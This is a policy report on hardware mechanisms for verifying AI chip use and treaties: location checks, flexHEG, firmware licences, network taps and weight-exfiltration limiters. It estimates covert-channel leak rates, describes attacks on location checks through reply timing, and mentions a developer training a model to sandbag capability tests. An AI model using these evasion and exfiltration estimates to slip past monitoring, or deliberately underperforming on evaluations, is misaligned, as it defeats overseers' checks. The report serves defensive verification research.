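The 180-day deadline was more realistic than it might seem. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) thought Nvidia could switch on location checks in as little as six months, because they need no new silicon. Two years for tamper protection is much tighter, and fits only the lower end of the CNAS range. But a law about new exports does not have to wait for old chips to go out of use, so the additional four years matter less than they would for a treaty. Reasonable deadlines therefore differ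 by mechanism, and a single figure for "on-chip governance" obscures this.

Legislation has also been slow. The bill reached the House in May 2025. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* described it as still moving through the legislative process, and by early December it was not yet law. The bill has now been in Congress for longer than the 18 months that CNAS gave as the minimum for the engineering.

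Petrie and Aarne took their 2027 deadline for flexHEG from companies' plans for new data centres, not from an estimate of how long the engineering would take. The deadline was one of their 25 design goals. Another was that the device should fit new types of chip at short notice, in case countries had not been able to cooperate in the years before a treaty.

### A device without a settled rule

An engineer designing a meter needs to know what it must count. Policy researchers often prefer to leave this open because they do not know which risks will matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that it was not yet clear which rules would be most appropriate, and asked for hardware whose rules could change later. The flexHEG memo asked for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers".

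Some hardware specialists want flexibility too. O'Gara and colleagues argue that new features take so long to reach the market that researchers cannot wait for governments to decide. They think engineers should create tools that governments and developers can later use or ignore.

But flexibility makes a chip less secure. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an AI chip a monitoring processor would need to see. Access to secure counters might be enough to enforce a limit on the number of operations, but if a later rule might cover training data or methods, the processor may need to read the chip's memory, where the model is stored. An engineer who has to prepare for every possible rule must build in the access that the most demanding one would need. Each additional connection gives attackers another way in and makes a leak of trade secrets more likely.

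In some cases nobody could write the rule down. Petrie and colleagues think that many safety properties of advanced models are still too vague for a device to check automatically while its owner is trying to deceive it. A chip's records might prove that a developer used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, but that would reveal little about whether the model is safe. A score on a test of dangerous abilities is easier to specify, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test.

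Exact rules also go out of date. Ansari notes that *fine-tuning*, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it compute for longer each time. A chip that could only enforce a limit on the size of training runs would miss both.

Petrie's 2025 off-switch takes the opposite approach. Each security block on the chip checks only whether it has a valid licence, which gives the engineer a fixed requirement and keeps the circuit below 40,000 transistors. Ansari suspects the real circuit would be larger. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against side channels and sudden voltage changes takes space, power and design effort, and Ansari thinks Petrie's transistor budget leaves little room for it.

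A narrow circuit can still support a flexible policy. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving a chip owner new licences only if auditors are satisfied with evidence from verification software about how the owner has used the chips. Officials could change the conditions for a licence without changing the chip. This looks like the most practical compromise so far, but it makes the licence issuer very powerful, and it is only as reliable as the evidence the auditors receive.

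The two approaches remain unreconciled, and the fund's 2024 grant round did not pay anyone simply to work out what the rules should be.

### Owners, regulators and rival states

Owners want a chip that keeps their secrets and does not stop working without good reason. Regulators want reports that owners cannot fake. If the owner and the regulator are in rival countries, each also has to worry that the manufacturer, or the manufacturer's government, has hidden something in the design.

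These interests can make the same behaviour look like a feature or an attack. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could deliberately delay its replies to a location check, so that the result confirms the right region but nothing more precise. O'Gara and colleagues list manipulated reply times among the possible attacks, and say that a regulator could respond to slow replies by assuming the worst. This conflict is easy to resolve by letting the owner add any delay that still leaves the reply fast enough to rule out a forbidden country.

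Agreeing on who should make the rules is harder. O'Gara and colleagues assume that democratic nations will agree on them. Petrie and colleagues want a device that could support agreements between rivals, with several major states approving each change. China could see a chip designed for rules set by democracies as a tool of American control, however well its engineers had protected it.

The documents also contradicted each other about privacy. CNAS said that on-chip mechanisms would need some form of inspection and a way to track who owned the chips. Several months later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund said that flexHEGs would remove the need for chip registers, location tracking and human inspections. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues, on the flexHEG side, came to largely agree with CNAS, at least for early devices.

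Whether designs should be open is still in dispute. A rival state will want to read the design of any device it must rely on, but the fund exempted tamper-evident parts from its open-source rule. According to Petrie and Aarne, secrecy is common in hardware security, where attackers have a greater advantage than they do in cryptography. Makers of the most highly certified enclosures publish little about how the enclosures work.

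In a treaty, the state that needs to inspect the enclosure is also the one most likely to attack it. The fund's exception would therefore let a company hide the part that a rival state would most want to check. A PUF enclosure might solve this, because its maker could in principle publish the design without revealing any device's key. Nobody seems to have shown that such an enclosure would still protect a high-power AI chip once its design was public.

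The processor poses a similar problem. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors, and one type has full access to the rest of the chip. It would be an excellent place for a rule-checker, but its design is proprietary. Petrie and colleagues want companies to publish such designs. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using a field-programmable gate array, whose configuration outsiders could read and whose regular structure might make hidden changes easier to find. O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the governance mechanism and keep the rest of the chip secret. That may satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival state would still not know what the secret part does.

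### Objections in principle

Some critics have understood the proposals and still questioned them. Rohlf, who works in software security, recommended the RAND and CNAS reports for their technical depth but doubted one of the main reasons for them, that larger models are dangerous. In April 2024, Rohlf wrote that people largely assume this and almost never support it with data. Rohlf also disliked measuring a model's ability by the amount of computation used to train it, but accepted that larger training runs had produced more capable models.

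Evidence that models can be dangerous has grown since then. O'Gara and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2024 finding that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This weakens Rohlf's first objection but not his second, because it does not show that computation is a good measure of which models are dangerous. Prateek Puri, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, has since argued that models well below the usual thresholds can also pose serious risks. According to Ansari, Puri found that lowering the thresholds to catch these models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

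Rohlf's practical objections are harder to answer. He argues that the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect, because an adversary would have the hardware and might never install a fix. It would also have to be in every sufficiently powerful GPU, or buyers would use the ones without it. He points to 18 semiconductor projects that China had signalled it would start in 2024. Petrie and colleagues concede that some computing power will always escape control, and that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones. They reply that flexHEGs would still cover the largest projects, which need more chips than anyone could easily hide.

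Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In an article that Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature, Mueller argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Ansari does not go that far, but warns that within a decade outsiders may be unable to detect large training runs if developers learn to spread them over many sites. Better tamper protection would not make those runs easier to detect.

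Another objection is that governments would abuse the mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an agency with so much information, and perhaps control over the chips, could extend its surveillance and would attract attackers even if it behaved well. They propose restricting the mechanisms to high-end data centre chips, and perhaps to risks so severe that punishment afterwards would be inadequate. They would also prefer chips to share data only with the owner's knowledge and consent. But consent would mean little if a government made the reports compulsory, which Petrie and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

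Petrie and colleagues argue that a device that only verifies claims would give states no new coercive power. They also say their flexHEG proposal assumes that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology. A reader who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the drawbacks, however good the engineering is. Petrie and colleagues grant that flexHEGs may prove excessive, as some critics think, or come too late, as others do. They still favor funding the research, partly because better hardware security would also protect AI models from theft.

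Ansari also wants governments to fund the research, but advises them not to pass laws that treat unfinished mechanisms as if they already worked, since regulators could not enforce such laws.

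## Which working arrangements produced usable results?

Location checks are the only mechanism so far to appear in both a bill in Congress and a company's product. They had a small scope and ran on chips customers already owned, which is the best-supported explanation for why some projects got further than others. The evidence is weaker that projects got further because they included people who knew both fields, had engineers as co-authors, set written, numerical requirements, or had attackers work with the builders.

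### Nine projects compared

Most of this work began with a paper, but some began with a meeting or a test site. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley that the Future of Life Institute initiated. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits discussed what a first system for verifying AI treaties should contain. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the start-up's plan for an adversarial test in which a host institute will supply the attackers.

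| Project | Who took part | Time | Product | Outside test | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's licensing report | Policy institute staff, some with technical training | Published January 2024 | Two mechanisms on paper | None published | A firmware design and a 2026 test of traffic limits |
| Firmware licensing | James Petrie, with advice from Gabriel Kulp and Onni Aarne | Published 2024 | A design on paper | None published | A funder asked for prototypes |
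| August 2024 workshop | Hardware security academics, machine learning and policy researchers | Workshop in 2024, paper in 2025 | 24 open questions | None | None known |
| FlexHEG | A think tank and a British research agency, then companies and universities | From August 2024; grants for 12 months | A three-part design and tests of a few parts | No complete device to test | Two calls for grant proposals |
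| Location checks | Think-tank researchers, unnamed prototype builders and, separately, Nvidia | 2024 to 2026 | A comparison of methods, a prototype and Nvidia's software | None published | A bill in Congress; over 100,000 monitored GPUs |
| Secure gateway | Researchers from MATS, the Oxford lab and elsewhere | Published April 2026 | A design and a software simulation | None yet | A system overview by the same first author |
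| Amodo's network taps | Company engineers, in contact with tap researchers | Under way | A pilot on a rack of H200 GPUs | None published | Too early |
| Berkeley workshop | About 40 people from several fields | Two days | Rough agreement on a first system | None | Plans for papers and demonstrations |
| Lucid's test site | A start-up and a host institute's attackers | Under way | Monitoring equipment on H100 servers | Planned from the start | Too early |

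Some of the nine cases share people or a funder, so one person's habits or one funder's preferences could look like a general pattern. Petrie worked on firmware licensing, the August 2024 paper and flexHEG. Aarne worked on location checks and flexHEG and advised on licensing. FLI helped pay for the flexHEG grants and later initiated the Berkeley workshop.

Failures are also hard to identify. Most recipients of the 2024 flexHEG grants have published no results, so outsiders can't tell whether those projects failed or succeeded privately. Much of the "later use" in the table is papers building on other papers, or funders asking for more work. If only devices in regular use counted, location checks would be the only success, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia drew on the earlier policy paper or prototype.

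### People who know both fields

Kulp is the clearest example of someone whose knowledge of both fields helped. He was first author of RAND's licensing report and a lead author of the August 2024 paper, which explained why a chip's existing counters could not serve as secure meters. He, Mauricio Baker and others later co-wrote the July 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which broke the task of checking an agreement into smaller goals.

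Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to meet two of those goals. They also built on the report's proposal for network taps and on similar ideas from two other groups. The work went from a broad report on treaties to a detailed device design in only nine months. Baker, who led the report, deserves much of the credit.

FlexHEG also had people who knew both hardware security and AI governance, including Petrie, but no published test of a complete device has followed. Nvidia put location software on a very large number of GPUs with a team that has no publicly named governance researcher. People with both kinds of knowledge seem to be good at turning a policy idea into a design, but building the device also takes money and access to the hardware.

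### Engineers as authors or advisers

The August 2024 paper shows that having hardware specialists as authors can make a proposal more specific. Its design for a counter that survives a power cut is detailed enough for another engineer to build or attack. But no later device, product or bill seems to have come from the paper.

Engineers who were not authors may have had more effect on network taps. In the acknowledgements to a research note on taps, Cankaya thanks five named members of Amodo Design and the rest of their team for technical feedback and "for getting involved with their own research". Amodo is now building a pilot that uses taps. The acknowledgement is the most direct account of engineers going from advising to building, though it does not establish that commenting on the note led the company to start its own work.

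The note includes technical details that such advisers can check. For example, an optical splitter that diverts 10% of a cable's light weakens the original signal by about half a decibel. Cankaya expects even this loss to measurably increase failures across a large data centre. Diverting only 5% would weaken the original signal less but give the tap a fainter copy. Cankaya does not say which details came from Amodo.

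Organisers can also reach engineers by holding workshops alongside their conferences. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a one-day workshop in May 2026 alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic security conference. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. Attendance was more than twice that of the Berkeley workshop, but it is too early to know whether the workshop will lead to any designs.

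### Requirements with numbers

The gateway project began with a written list of requirements. The device had to capture all traffic in and out of a data centre, work at sites with at least 100,000 AI chips, and process millions of packets per second. It had to stop the owner from hiding "significant amounts of information" in the traffic. The list did not define "significant", but Cankaya and colleagues then estimated how much data could still leak from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

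Small differences in replies could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An owner could also send a message by faking hardware failures, but this method would carry only about 1 kilobit a day, because the cluster would have about 96 real failures a day and the point at which each reply broke off could encode 13 bits. The first leak is nearly three billion times faster than the second. With those figures, the team could tell future researchers which problem to solve first.

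Location checks support this explanation less than they appear to. A first prototype already existed when Longview Philanthropy published its accuracy range. The US Commerce Department's 2023 example of a 256-chip set was even more exact, but no chipmaker seems to have built it.

FlexHEG is the strongest counter-example. In a 2025 talk, Dalrymple defined it as "a set of requirements or specifications". The Survival and Flourishing Fund required applicants to state their conditions for success and their delivery dates. The essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024. But it also reports finding no active flexHEG projects by early 2026, and suggests that progress had stalled because the work was expensive and companies had little reason to adopt the result.

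The fund may also have set the wrong kind of numerical requirements. It specified technology readiness levels (TRLs) and a 12-month schedule but left the technical criteria to each applicant. For example, it did not specify how long an enclosure had to resist a drill or how much an attack on each chip had to cost. Two teams could both meet the schedule with parts that offered different levels of protection.

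### Small projects on existing hardware

Location checks could use keys and security features that Nvidia's GPUs already had, so the company could deliver the checks as software. Participants in the Berkeley workshop also preferred to start with existing parts. Cankaya says a "key driver" of their growing interest in engineering work was that a small demonstration with off-the-shelf components could still resemble a real treaty system.

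Workshop participants could already discuss which components to buy. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while field-programmable gate arrays offer better security. Participants also found a possible conflict with the proposed Security Level 5 standard. A site that meets the standard may have to encrypt its internal traffic, which makes that traffic harder to check with a tap. Participants discussed ways around this before anyone had built the equipment.

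Existing hardware influenced even flexHEG. Dalrymple said the original design had a separate rule-checking processor because the team planned to demonstrate it with a current Nvidia chip. A future AI chip could include the rule-checking processor on the same piece of silicon.

Petrie's firmware licence is the main counter-example. It was simple and used existing chips, but no one seems to have built a working prototype. One likely reason is that an outside team cannot load its own firmware onto a chip that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Location checks also needed Nvidia's help, but Nvidia had a commercial reason to help because the checks could make export approvals easier for its customers. A tap needs no help from the chipmaker if the data centre's owner agrees to attach it to a cable.

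A project seems more likely to succeed if its team can change the hardware itself, or if the company that controls the hardware wants the change. A team that chooses a small project also gives up other options. For example, a regulator can't use location checks to learn what a chip is computing. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that people working to a tight deadline must make "strategic bets" instead of "keeping all options open". O'Gara and colleagues put more weight on flexible tools.

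### Attackers who work with the builders

Longview Philanthropy's call required anyone who tested new devices to work "in close coordination with the researchers developing them". Testers who know the design can find flaws faster, and builders who hear about flaws early can repair them. The evidence on this arrangement is very thin, because no team in the table has published the results of a hostile test and Longview has not published any results from this part of its call.

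The best supporting case is criticism of a design on paper, such as the online exchange about exact reruns in Cankaya's system overview. The exchange may have kept engineers from building a training check too early, but a written objection is a much easier test than a laboratory attack.

Lucid Computing keeps attackers and builders further apart. It does not review the attackers' test plan in advance, and the two sides agree on publication terms before testing begins. The first set-up has two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, and the attackers will try to disprove three claims about how the servers are used.

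Close contact with attackers helps builders improve a device, but a regulator or rival state has more reason to believe the test results if the attackers are independent. A project could have both if the attackers could study the design and question the builders, and the builders had no control over the test plan or publication. Attackers also need somewhere to work. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the company offers qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find, though it does not guarantee that GPUs will be available.

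Some participants look to older security projects for guidance. Amodo Design compares AI verification with Project Vela, a US programme for detecting nuclear tests, and with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. It credits scientists, engineers, diplomats and funders "all working together". The 1988 experiment went further than Longview or Lucid because each side let its rival take the measurements. AI verification is far from that kind of cooperation. Participants in the Berkeley workshop found that a community working on AI treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China.

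Dalrymple drew a different comparison, with HACMS, a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017. Dalrymple believed it proved that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, but was less sure that they could protect hardware from physical attack. HACMS is therefore better evidence that a governance device's software can be made secure than that its enclosure can.

### A sample project brief

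A project to limit how fast data can leave a server shows how the two professions could divide their decisions. The server holds a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. These often fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a slow enough connection makes them hard to steal. Longview Philanthropy wanted to fund such limiters in 2025, when US export rules required them for some models held abroad. It warned that a basic software limit is easy to write but hard to secure against a determined attacker.

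The following brief is hypothetical and assumes that one server with eight GPUs holds 500 gigabytes of weights. Cankaya cites an average output of about 14,800 tokens per second for a similar server and allows 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it overhead rather than text. Legitimate traffic would then need 3.7 megabytes per second. At that speed, a thief could copy the weights in about 38 hours.

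Engineers could remove the packaging before the data leaves the server and add it back outside. Three bytes can identify any token in a vocabulary of 200,000, so the server would need to send only about 45 kilobytes per second. At that rate, the theft would take about 129 days.

A trusted facility could also rerun the replies and compare the results. A thief could then hide data only in the small differences that the facility accepts. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences can carry about 0.1 bits per token, or 1,480 bits per second from this server. At that rate, copying the weights would take about 86 years.

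| Item | Illustrative requirement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody may copy the weights off the server. All outgoing data passes through a limiter set to 45 kilobytes per second, and a trusted facility reruns the replies. | The regulator sets the rule; engineers calculate the speed from honest traffic |
| Adversary | An insider who controls all the server's software but wants to avoid discovery. Guards prevent unsupervised access to the limiter and cables. | Governance researchers, with the developer's security staff |
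| Permitted leak | At most 2 kilobits per second, or about 8 gigabytes a year | The regulator and the owner of the weights, after machine learning specialists advise on the value of a partial copy |
| Cost limit | 1% of the server's price and a tenth of a second of extra delay | The data centre operator and the regulator |
| Test | For 30 days, outside attackers try to send out a file of random data. The design fails if they recover more than 650 megabytes. | The attackers write the plan and publish the result; the builders may answer questions but not block publication |

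The test limit of 650 megabytes is roughly the amount of data that could be sent in 30 days at 2 kilobits per second. The file contains random data so that the attackers cannot compress it or guess the missing parts.

The regulator would also have to decide whether the permitted leak applies to each server or to each model. If a developer runs the same model on 1,000 servers, a thief could take a different part of the weights from each one. At 1,480 bits per second from every server, the thief would have the complete file in about a month. If all 1,000 servers had to share the limit of 2 kilobits per second, each could leak only 2 bits per second. The engineers would have to make the reruns almost perfectly exact, which is much harder than the project in the table.
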